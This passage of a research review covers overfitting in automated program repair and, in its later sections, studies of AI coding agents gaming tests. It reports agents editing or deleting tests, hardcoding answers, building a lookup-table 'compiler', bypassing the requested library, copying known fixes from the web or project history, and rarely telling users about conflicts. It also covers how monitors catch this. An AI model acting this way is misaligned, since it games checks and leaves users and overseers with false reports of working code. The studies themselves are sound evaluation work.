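After 2015, researchers tried to reduce overfitting in two ways. Some gave repair tools better tests, so that fewer wrong patches would pass. Others built tools that were more likely to write correct patches, by analyzing the code, imitating human fixes or, later, using language models. Both approaches helped in some cases, but about 10% to 90% of passing patches were still wrong, depending on the tool and the tests.

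### Java programs with thousands of tests

Weak test scripts in a few old C projects could have caused GenProg's poor results. Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, extended their earlier experiment on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in widely used Java projects. The four projects they chose had about 231,000 lines of code and 12,182 tests, written with modern testing tools. They ran jGenProg and jKali, which are Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and Nopol, which changes faulty `if` conditions or adds missing ones.

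The tools patched 47 of the 224 bugs. Martinez and colleagues then spent more than ten full days comparing all 84 patches with the developers' own fixes.

| Tool | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

The team could not judge 12 of the patches because they lacked the expert knowledge, often mathematical, to do so. Even if all 12 were correct, nearly three-quarters of the patches would still be wrong. Martinez and colleagues had written all three tools, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

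For 21 bugs, they blamed the tests, which specified the faulty feature so weakly that a tool could remove or skip it. Where the tests were better, the wrong patches tended to fit the test data instead. For example, if the failing test used a 2×2 matrix, a patch might work only for matrices of that size.

In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues (2020) used held-out tests instead of manual inspection. They ran four tools on 357 Defects4J bugs: GenProg; RSRepair; Par, which applies 12 templates based on human fixes; and SimFix, which combines common human changes with similar code from the same project. For 71 of the patched bugs, they could build a thorough held-out suite by recording how the developers' corrected program behaved. The median suite had 648 tests.

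Only 13.8 per cent of Par's patches passed every held-out test, compared with 19.5 per cent for RSRepair, 24.3 per cent for GenProg and 46.1 per cent for SimFix. SimFix's lead suggests that information about human fixes can help, but Par also used such information and came last.

The average patch passed about 96 per cent of the held-out tests, less than the 98.3 per cent that the faulty programs had passed on average before repair. Even when Motwani and colleagues considered only each tool's best patch for each bug, 65 per cent of these patches left the score unchanged or lowered it. The held-out tests may be slightly too strict, since they record the behaviour of one particular correct program.

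Larger test suites led to slightly better patches. For GenProg, each additional test was associated with an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the held-out score. Suites that ran more of the code did not reliably produce better patches. One likely reason is that a test can run a line of code without checking whether its result is right.

### Tools that calculate what a patch must do

GenProg can copy statements but cannot write a new condition. Other tools work out what value a suspicious expression should have and then build an expression that produces it. Le, Thung and colleagues studied one such tool, Angelix, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* (2018).

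1. Angelix picks a suspicious expression, such as the condition of an `if` statement.
2. It replaces the expression with an unknown, runs a few tests and calculates which values of the unknown would make them pass. This technique is called symbolic execution.
3. It searches for an expression, made of variables, operators and constants, that has the required values.
4. It runs the whole test suite. If a test fails, Angelix adds it to the requirements for later attempts.

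Suppose a test sets `x` to 1 and `y` to 2 and requires the expression to equal 1. Both `x` and `y - x` pass. Angelix chooses whichever is closer to the original code, so if the faulty expression was `x - y`, it may choose `y - x`. This is a sensible guess about what the programmer meant, but the test supports both equally. A second test in which `x` is 1, `y` is 3, and the result must be 2 would rule out `x`.

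Like SPR and Prophet, Angelix can write conditions that single out the tested inputs, because it can use constants. Le and colleagues describe a student's program for finding a median that Angelix patched incorrectly. Two other search methods found a correct patch, which Le and colleagues attribute to those methods being able to try variables before constants.

They tested Angelix on the student programs from Davis, using the instructor's tests for the repair and holding out the generated tests to check the patches. Of 81 patches, 61 overfitted. On Codeflaws, a collection of programs from coding contests, 44 of 81 overfitted. Angelix's predecessor, SemFix, overfitted more often, at about 90 per cent on the student programs and 68 per cent on Codeflaws.

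Adding tests sometimes led to a much better patch. Angelix based its first patch for another median program on the input 6, 2, 8, and the patch failed on 8, 2, 6. With 8, 2, 6 added as a test, Angelix found a patch that passed all the held-out tests. But across the student programs, using three-quarters of the instructor's tests instead of one quarter reduced Angelix's overfitting rate only from about 84 to 79 per cent.

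Angelix normally starts with two tests and adds others as needed. Le and colleagues tried to improve its results on Codeflaws by making it use all the available tests from the start, but this increased the number of overfitted patches. Angelix produced 126 patches instead of 81, and 102 of the 126 overfitted. Each contest program had only about three tests for the repair, compared with about 40 held-out tests, so many wrong patches could pass even the full repair set.

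### Why a new test needs a known answer

One extra test can lead a tool to a correct patch, and a computer can easily choose inputs for hundreds more. The difficulty is knowing the right result for each input, which software testers call the oracle problem. In the leap-year exercise, a generator can pick the year 1900, but it cannot determine that the answer should be false unless someone supplies the century rule.

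Test generators often avoid the problem by recording what the current program does. This is useful for detecting later changes, but here the current program contains the bug. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, illustrate the danger with a function like this one:

```java
int add(int x, int y) {
    if (x == 10) return x - y;  // the bug
    return x + y;
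}
```

For inputs 5 and 5, the generator correctly records 10, but for 10 and 8 it records 2 instead of 18. A repair tool that has to pass the second test cannot produce a correct patch.

Yu and colleagues distinguish two ways a patch can overfit. It can fix the bug for only some of the affected inputs, or it can make the program fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Generated tests take their expected answers from the old program, so they can catch the second problem, where those answers were right. They can do little about the first, because the old program's answers are wrong for the inputs the bug affects.

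The results match this reasoning. Yu and colleagues added generated tests to Nopol's requirements and discarded any that contradicted the human-written tests. In the 2018 version of the study, they report that this reduced broken behaviour for 16 of 19 bugs but had minimal effect on incomplete fixes. In the 2017 version, they had concluded that generated tests could change a patch but did not turn incorrect patches into correct ones, whereas in the 2018 version they report some additional correct patches.

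Generated tests may not be good enough even when their expected results are correct. Motwani and colleagues took the expected results from the developers' corrected programs, yet GenProg and RSRepair still produced worse patches with these tests than with the developers' own. That comparison covers only 12 bugs for GenProg and 13 for RSRepair. For 31 of the 68 bugs considered, none of the generated tests exposed the bug.

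### Checking patches against a full specification

Held-out tests, too, check only a sample of a program's behaviour. In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) returned to the Davis student programs and wrote a formal specification for each assignment, stating exactly what the output must be for any valid input. They then used Pex, which analyses code to find inputs that make a program break its specification. When Pex found such an input, they ran the original patched program on it to confirm the failure.

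They also gave the repair tools about 100 or 1,000 extra tests per assignment, with expected results taken from a correct program. The table totals their figures across the six assignments. Each cell gives the number of programs patched, followed by the number for which Pex found no fault.

| Tool | Faulty programs | Original tests | About 100 more | About 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nopol | 297 | 32, 6 correct | 8, 6 correct | 8, 6 correct |
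| Angelix | 359 | 89, 23 correct | 36, 33 correct | 20, 16 correct |
| GenProg | 570 | 127, 30 correct | 256, 10 correct | 193, 11 correct |

With 100 more tests, Nopol lost 24 wrong patches and none of its correct ones. Angelix did even better. Its correct patches rose from 23 to 33, and only three wrong ones remained. That gain disappeared at 1,000 tests, when Angelix exceeded the two-hour time limit on 69 programs. Zemín and colleagues conclude that larger suites reduce wrong patches without making the tools more effective, but their figures show that Angelix was clearly more effective at 100 tests.

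GenProg produced twice as many passing patches with the larger test suite as with the original tests. This is strange because any patch that passes the larger suite would also pass the original tests, so extra tests should make passing patches rarer. Zemín and colleagues attribute the increase to GenProg's randomness, but that seems insufficient to explain such a large change. An unnoticed fault in how the experiment ran the extra tests would also explain it. With the original tests, GenProg correctly repaired 30 of 570 programs, or about 5 per cent, which is easier to believe.

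Zemín and colleagues also examined the Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published. Pex found faults in 342 of the 422 distinct patches that passed the instructor's tests, or 81 per cent. Zemín and colleagues take this as strong evidence that held-out tests miss most wrong patches. But the published files don't clearly show which experiment each patch came from. Angelix may have used the instructor's tests to produce some of them, in which case the tests were not held out for those patches. The figure shows that passing a handful of tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct, but it is a poor estimate of how often truly held-out tests miss wrong patches.

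### What programmers do with a wrong patch

Companies that use repair tools usually have a programmer review each patch. *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) tested how well this works with 40 computer science students with a median of six years of programming experience. Each student tried to fix four real Java bugs, with about 30 minutes for each. They got no suggestion for one bug. For the others, they got the developers' fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a wrong patch from a repair tool that passed all the project's tests. The students didn't know which kind they had.

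| Suggestion | Correct | Passes the tests but wrong | Fails a test | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong patch from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has more than 40 entries because the tool's patch for one bug was identical to the developers' fix, and the study counted those attempts under both headings.

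The researchers had told the students that passing all the tests doesn't necessarily mean a bug is fixed. But 27 of the 40 who saw a wrong patch submitted code that passed the tests but was wrong, compared with six of the 40 who saw no suggestion. Students rated the quality of the wrong suggestions lower, so some may have had doubts and submitted the code anyway. The study found no evidence that experience helped.

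The fall in correct submissions, from 15 to eight, is less certain, with a p-value of 0.06. The study also doesn't show whether repair tools help overall, because the researchers chose how many suggestions would be correct. If a tool is usually right, the large benefit of correct patches could easily outweigh the harm from incorrect ones.

### Language models as patch authors

A language model has two advantages over the older tools. It can read a description of the problem, and it has been trained on a great deal of correct code. It should therefore write correct patches more often, and passing a test should be better evidence that a patch is correct.

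Most research on such models uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, the model gets a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests used to evaluate it. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for unfair tests.

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mentioned earlier. The experiment used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with no further training of the models. For each task, one system wrote a patch, and another used the issue report to write a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the new. SWE-bench's own tests served as the held-out tests.

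Of the 229 patches that passed the generated test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 (21.8 per cent) failed the held-out tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0 per cent) failed. These rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now well behind the best available.

When a patch failed its generated test, the model could revise the patch or the test, up to 15 times. With each model, this produced 22 more passing patches, most of which were wrong. The overall overfitting rate rose to 25.5 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Revision still solved a few more tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it appeared to solve seven, but one of those patches had been correct before revision, and revision broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was four.

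Ahmed and colleagues then hid the test from the models to keep them from writing code to fit it. The table combines the results for both models.

| What the model saw | Revisions that passed | Of which failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test and details of the failure | 44 | 28 (64%) |
| Details of the failure, but not the test | 35 | 25 (71%) |
| Only that the test had failed | 30 | 19 (63%) |

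Hiding the test made it harder for patches to pass, but those that passed were about as likely to be wrong as when the test was visible. The sample was small, so a modest benefit may not have shown up. Similarly, the Davis students overfitted even though they saw only a score.

Some of the patches fit the test very closely. In one task about handling quotation marks, the revised code made three text replacements just to pass the generated test. In other cases, models used reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate itself, to reach methods that other code wasn't supposed to call. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as tricking the test, although they don't investigate whether the models meant to.

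The test-writing system produced a valid test for only 63 per cent of tasks, so many of the other failures may have come from faulty tests. Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving the models SWE-bench's own tests for the reported bug, while hiding the tests for existing behaviour. The overfitting rate fell to 5.8 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of this fall is automatic, because a patch could no longer pass the visible test and then fail the benchmark's test for the same bug. The fall still suggests that the quality of the test mattered more than whether the model had access to it.

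### Are passing SWE-bench patches correct?

The older tools were given the tests used to evaluate their patches, but SWE-bench hides its tests. A wrong patch that passes the hidden tests usually contains an honest mistake that they missed, like the leap-year submission that left out the century rule.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked passing patches from three coding tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests, 7.8 per cent of these patches failed.

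Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that would give different results for a tool's patch and the developers' fix. Such a test existed for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, because the reports often leave details open. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the tools' success rates by a little over six percentage points.

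One of the wrong patches looks much like GenProg's patches. SymPy, a mathematics library, does not allow points with imaginary coordinates, but because of a bug it also rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. The developers corrected the check. The tool's patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which allowed imaginary points as well as ordinary ones.

Other studies report broadly similar or higher figures. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues inspected 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent and found that 12.75 per cent passed the tests but were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests don't run. It then creates deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them.

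These stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed, or about 20 per cent, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of the rejected submissions may have been correct, because the method uses the developers' fix to create tests and can reject a patch that solves the problem in another valid way. Before the main evaluation, the researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests, but others like them may have remained.

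An error rate between 10 and 20 per cent is a big improvement on GenProg, whose plausible patches were wrong in 105 of 110 cases, although the tasks and checks were different. Maintainers may still reject a correct patch because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or doesn't suit the rest of the code, and none of the checks measured these qualities.

### Trying again until something passes

When a patch fails, the simplest response is to ask the model for another one. Ahmed and colleagues report that Stroebl and colleagues studied this method on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming exercises. A loop generated programs until one passed the visible tests, but that program could still fail the held-out tests. The loop used the visible tests only to choose among finished programs, not to improve them.

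The earlier formula for how often a passing program is correct shows the limits of this method. Let c be the probability that a model's attempt is correct, and f the probability that a wrong attempt passes the tests. If every correct program passes and the attempts are independent, the first passing program is correct with probability

c / (c + (1 − c)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more retries do not make the first passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose the tests accept one wrong program in ten (f = 0.1). If a weak model is right 20 per cent of the time, its first passing program is correct in about 71 per cent of cases. A stronger model that is right 80 per cent of the time exceeds that with a single untested attempt, and its first passing program is correct in about 98 per cent of cases.

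Over a set of tasks, extra attempts can raise the share of wrong patches. The model passes the easy tasks early, so later attempts go to the tasks where c is low. If the model cannot solve a task at all, c is zero and every patch that passes is wrong. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, revisions went only to tasks where the first patch and its test had not agreed. This may explain why about two-thirds of the revised patches were wrong, compared with between a fifth and a third of the first ones.

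This kind of selection doesn't change the model, so a wrong patch that passes the tests doesn't make the model more likely to write similar ones later. It can if developers use the test results to train the model. They may have trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o this way before Ahmed and colleagues used them, so the experiment may not completely isolate the effect of selection. GenProg, Angelix and Nopol had no such training, and their patches still overfitted.

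## How do AI coding agents game their tests?

SWE-bench hides its tests from coding agents, but agents often have much more access. They may be able to read the tests, run them after every change, edit any file, look through the project's history and search the web. This access gives them four ways to pass the tests without doing what the task is meant to measure.

| Way of passing | In the leap-year exercise | What usually exposes it |
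|---|---|---|
| Narrow code | A rule that covers the tested years but not 1900 | Held-out tests |
| Hardcoding | A list of the tested years | Held-out tests |
| Altering the tests | Changing the expected answer for 2000 | Running the original tests again |
| Retrieving the answer | Copying the teacher's solution from a shared folder | A record of what the agent did |

Narrow code may be an honest mistake, but the other three are hard to produce by accident. Retrieving the answer is like a student's program calling the teacher's reference solution. The resulting program is often correct, and then held-out tests can't detect the retrieval. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen language model team, lists copying a known fix, searching the web for clues to it and reconstructing it from the project's history as separate behaviours.

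### Tests that contradict the task

In ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025, Zhong and colleagues gave agents tasks whose tests no correct program could pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected result with a wrong one. A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds a copy that expects a different result. For SWE-bench, they ran the developers' own fix against the altered tests and discarded any task whose tests the fix still passed. The final set has 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 contest problems, each in both versions.

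The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0 per cent. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent.

GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off contest problems. One possible reason is that a contest problem states exactly what the output should be, while a bug report often leaves details open, so an agent may treat the test as the better guide.

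On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of the passes that Zhong and colleagues classified. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They edited tests and hardcoded answers, but they also wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, and programs that returned a different answer the second time they were given the same input. The last method can satisfy two tests that contradict each other.

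Instructions made a large difference on the contest problems. With looser instructions, GPT-5 passed up to 92 per cent of the conflicting problems, but only 1 per cent when told to stop and report flawed tests. The rate for o3 fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Under the loosest instructions, the model had to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a pass there is weak evidence of disobedience. But rates also exceeded 85 per cent with a version that didn't mention passing the tests. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions lowered the rates much less, from 66 to 54 per cent for GPT-5 and from 55 to 50 per cent for Opus 4.1.

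Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary SWE-bench tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they did as well on ordinary tasks as before. Read-only access helped most with models like Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but didn't prevent hardcoding. Giving agents several attempts with feedback raised the average rate on conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

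Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the task by asking for human help. GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models therefore seem to have passed many of these tasks only because they had no accepted way to give up.

Not every pass would harm a user. A programmer who corrects a wrong test does something useful, provided they tell someone. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a later study with impossible coding tasks, checked whether agents tell the user. The agent clearly explained the conflict in only 72 of 264 cheating episodes, or 27 per cent. Without that explanation, a report that all tests pass is literally true but omits the conflict, which is what the user most needs to know about.

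### Contest problems that agents can solve honestly

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) mostly used problems that have an honest solution. The researchers gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, with ten minutes for each. The agents worked in a folder containing the problem, an empty solution file, the tests and the program that runs the tests. They could edit all of these files, but they didn't know that the researchers had held back about 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten per problem.

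Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for example because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. The table shows how many solutions from three commercial agents in 2025 gamed the tests or came close to it.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoding, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Altered tests, 145 clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
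| Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hardcoding, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A heuristic solution is a form of narrow code that has some logic but doesn't solve the problem in general. It might work out the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort.

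GPT-5 hardcoded answers for four of the nine ambiguous problems but only one of the 145 clear ones. Nine problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that agents hardcode mostly when they have no other way to pass. But in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 almost never passed altered contest problems, even when it had tools for editing files. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hardcode an arbitrary but valid answer than a wrong one.

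EvilGenie also compares three ways of detecting gaming:

- Held-out tests made both kinds of error. Four honest programs failed one, usually because they were too slow, while three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed them all. Some hardcoded programs didn't even pass the visible tests, so a study that examines only passing programs would miss them.
- Checking for changes to the test files mostly caught Gemini deleting the test program after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to tidy up after itself.
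- Language models that read the finished code did best. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. However, Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so all three methods may have missed some cases.

Contest programs are easier to judge because they are short. Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to monitor for cheating, and the monitors detected 86 to 89 per cent of cases on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one case that a monitor missed, the agent's output described its code as preserving compatibility with older versions, but the code did the opposite of what the task required.

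### Large programs that work one feature at a time

The SpecBench tasks are much longer. Their reference programs range from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported results for Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A search program repeatedly prompted each agent for a better version of its code, using the visible tests as a guide.

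The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most set-ups. Claude Code's score was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests, which combine features that the visible tests check separately. The worst gaps were in the longest tasks. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the worst-case gap was 21 points, and for those over 25,000 lines it was 100. Zhao and colleagues estimate the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, as roughly

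gap = a + 27 × log₁₀(lines of code),

where a is a constant. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 lines therefore adds about 27 points. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single task.

The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up each program in the table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

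Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Codex also wrote the table, but the search program made it the final result because it compared versions only by their visible scores. GenProg similarly kept any patch that passed its tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In a more typical case, an agent wrote a SQL database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. It failed the rest because the agent had written separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the two parts couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, although their measure counts it as reward hacking.

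They also tried adding visible tests that combine features. For the SQL database, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agent could build a better program when the tests required it. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, it barely changed, perhaps because the combinations were too hard for the agents.

Even close human supervision didn't remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. It had been developed using a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as those that declare the same variable twice. The suite used during development contained only valid programs, so the compiler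 never had to reject anything to pass. The libtiff tests had the same gap when GenProg removed a security check.

### The same task with and without tests

The agents in these studies might have written narrow code even without visible tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) therefore varied whether agents had tests at all. All three work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot CLI, the agent they studied.

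The agents had to rebuild an interactive table for web pages as a library, a set of reusable parts for other programmers. The original uses the web framework React, and the new version had to use another, Angular. The 222 tests clicked and typed in the table as a user would. Since a library does nothing by itself, the tests ran on a demo page that would normally call the library.

Ma and colleagues ran the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no tests. In the other 12, it could run the tests and see the names of the ones that failed, but it couldn't see the test code.

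Without the tests, all six runs produced real but incomplete libraries. When Ma and colleagues later ran the tests on these libraries, they passed between 148 and 189. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of these, at least one of four main parts of the library was unused or missing, because the agent had put the tested behaviour directly into the demo page. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

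To check this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the library's resizing code had not affected the score. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

The remaining run supports the same explanation. GPT-5.5 had the tests but never ran them, and it wrote a genuine library that passed 161 tests. Having the tests therefore wasn't enough to produce the effect.

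The provided tests also replaced the agents' own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without the provided tests, and none in the runs with them. Students who can run the autograder freely have a similar reason not to write their own tests.

In half of the 12 runs, the instructions described the tests as a development aid, not the goal. Under those instructions, Claude's demo used the library in all three runs, compared with one of three under looser instructions. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run in which it used the tests, regardless of the instructions.

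Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. It is still specification gaming in the broader sense, since the agents met the measured criterion and neglected the written request. They closely resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who neglects whatever the employer doesn't measure. The study used only one task, with three runs for each combination of model and conditions, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

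### Looking up the answer

Benchmarks like SWE-bench use bugs that developers have already fixed, so the fix may be on the web, or in the project's history if the benchmark's copy of the project includes later versions. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reported how often agents use these sources. Jain's company, Cursor, sells a coding agent and promotes its own private benchmark, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, came out worst in one of the comparisons.

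A language model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from real projects. The reviewing model could see everything the agent did but not whether the solution passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57 per cent of the runs and in the project's history in 9 per cent. Of the successful solutions, 63 per cent came from a known fix.

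Jain then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score fell.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 (from 74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, highest effort | 14.1 (from 87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Not reported | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, highest effort | Under 1 | Under 1 |

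A fall in the score understates the extent of copying. If 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes used a known fix, it copied the answer for about 55 per cent of all tasks and solved about 32 per cent by itself. Without access, it solved 73 per cent. Assuming that included the same 32 per cent, the other 41 per cent or so came from the 55 per cent it had copied before. On this rough estimate, Opus 4.8 could have solved about three-quarters of the copied tasks without help.

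This also weakens Jain's conclusion that newer models game much more than older ones. Opus 4.6's score hardly changed, but the model may have looked up fixes for tasks it could solve anyway. Only an audit of its runs, like the one for Opus 4.8, would show whether it did.

Some agents may also have copied the original fix because the task was broken. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If a test requires a detail that the task description omits, copying the fix may be the only reliable way to pass.

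Whether looking up a fix counts as gaming depends on what the score is used to measure. A working programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug would normally use it, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow this. Looking up fixes becomes a problem when people read the score as a measure of how well a model can solve new problems.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents would search for an existing fix that wasn't there. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui removed later versions from the projects' history and cut off the network. The agents could read files and propose a solution but not change anything. Nearly all of the eight models from Chinese developers tried to find the fix. When the ordinary history contained nothing, some searched for deleted versions or looked through the rest of the computer. In one run, a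 DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that this looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the files.

Gui found no attempt of this kind in 60 runs of the ninth model, Opus 4.8, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain's audit of the same model, published five months earlier, makes that doubtful, although the conditions were different: Jain's agents could search the web, edit code and use the highest effort setting. Gui's count for the other models may be somewhat too high, because it includes actions that can be ordinary exploration, such as listing installed software. Gui did not test any OpenAI models.

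### A sharp fall in the newest models

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison across generations of agents and covers 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The researchers work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. They used language models to judge each run and counted a violation only if the evidence showed a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. To check these judgments, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models gave the same answer as they did on all 31.

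The table shows the share of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

| Developer | Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

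Tasks drop out of the comparison if a model fails them once it stops copying answers, but this explains only a little of the fall. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67 per cent.

A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not make sure that every model could reach the same project history and websites. Most of the fall was in copying from project history. Across all five benchmarks, these violations dropped from 84 to one between the two latest OpenAI models and from 33 to seven between the two latest Anthropic models. The newer models may have stopped looking, or they may have had less to find, so Luo and colleagues do not credit the drop to better behaviour.

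*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports separate evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

### Do stronger models game more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models. In the May 2026 version of *EvilGenie*, which adds Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gabor and colleagues report no clear trend over time across all models, but a decline in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models. Rogero also describes the evidence as mixed.

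The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. The gap in SpecBench includes honest failures to build a working program. Weaker models fail more often, so they would have larger gaps even if no model ever gamed a test. In ImpossibleBench, no honest program can pass, so a lack of programming skill cannot raise the score. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures whether models take shortcuts when an honest solution is available.

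Stronger models also have less need for shortcuts on tasks they can solve. Let c be the probability that a model solves a task honestly, and g the probability that it games the tests successfully if it can't. If it games only after failing, it does so on a share

(1 − c)g

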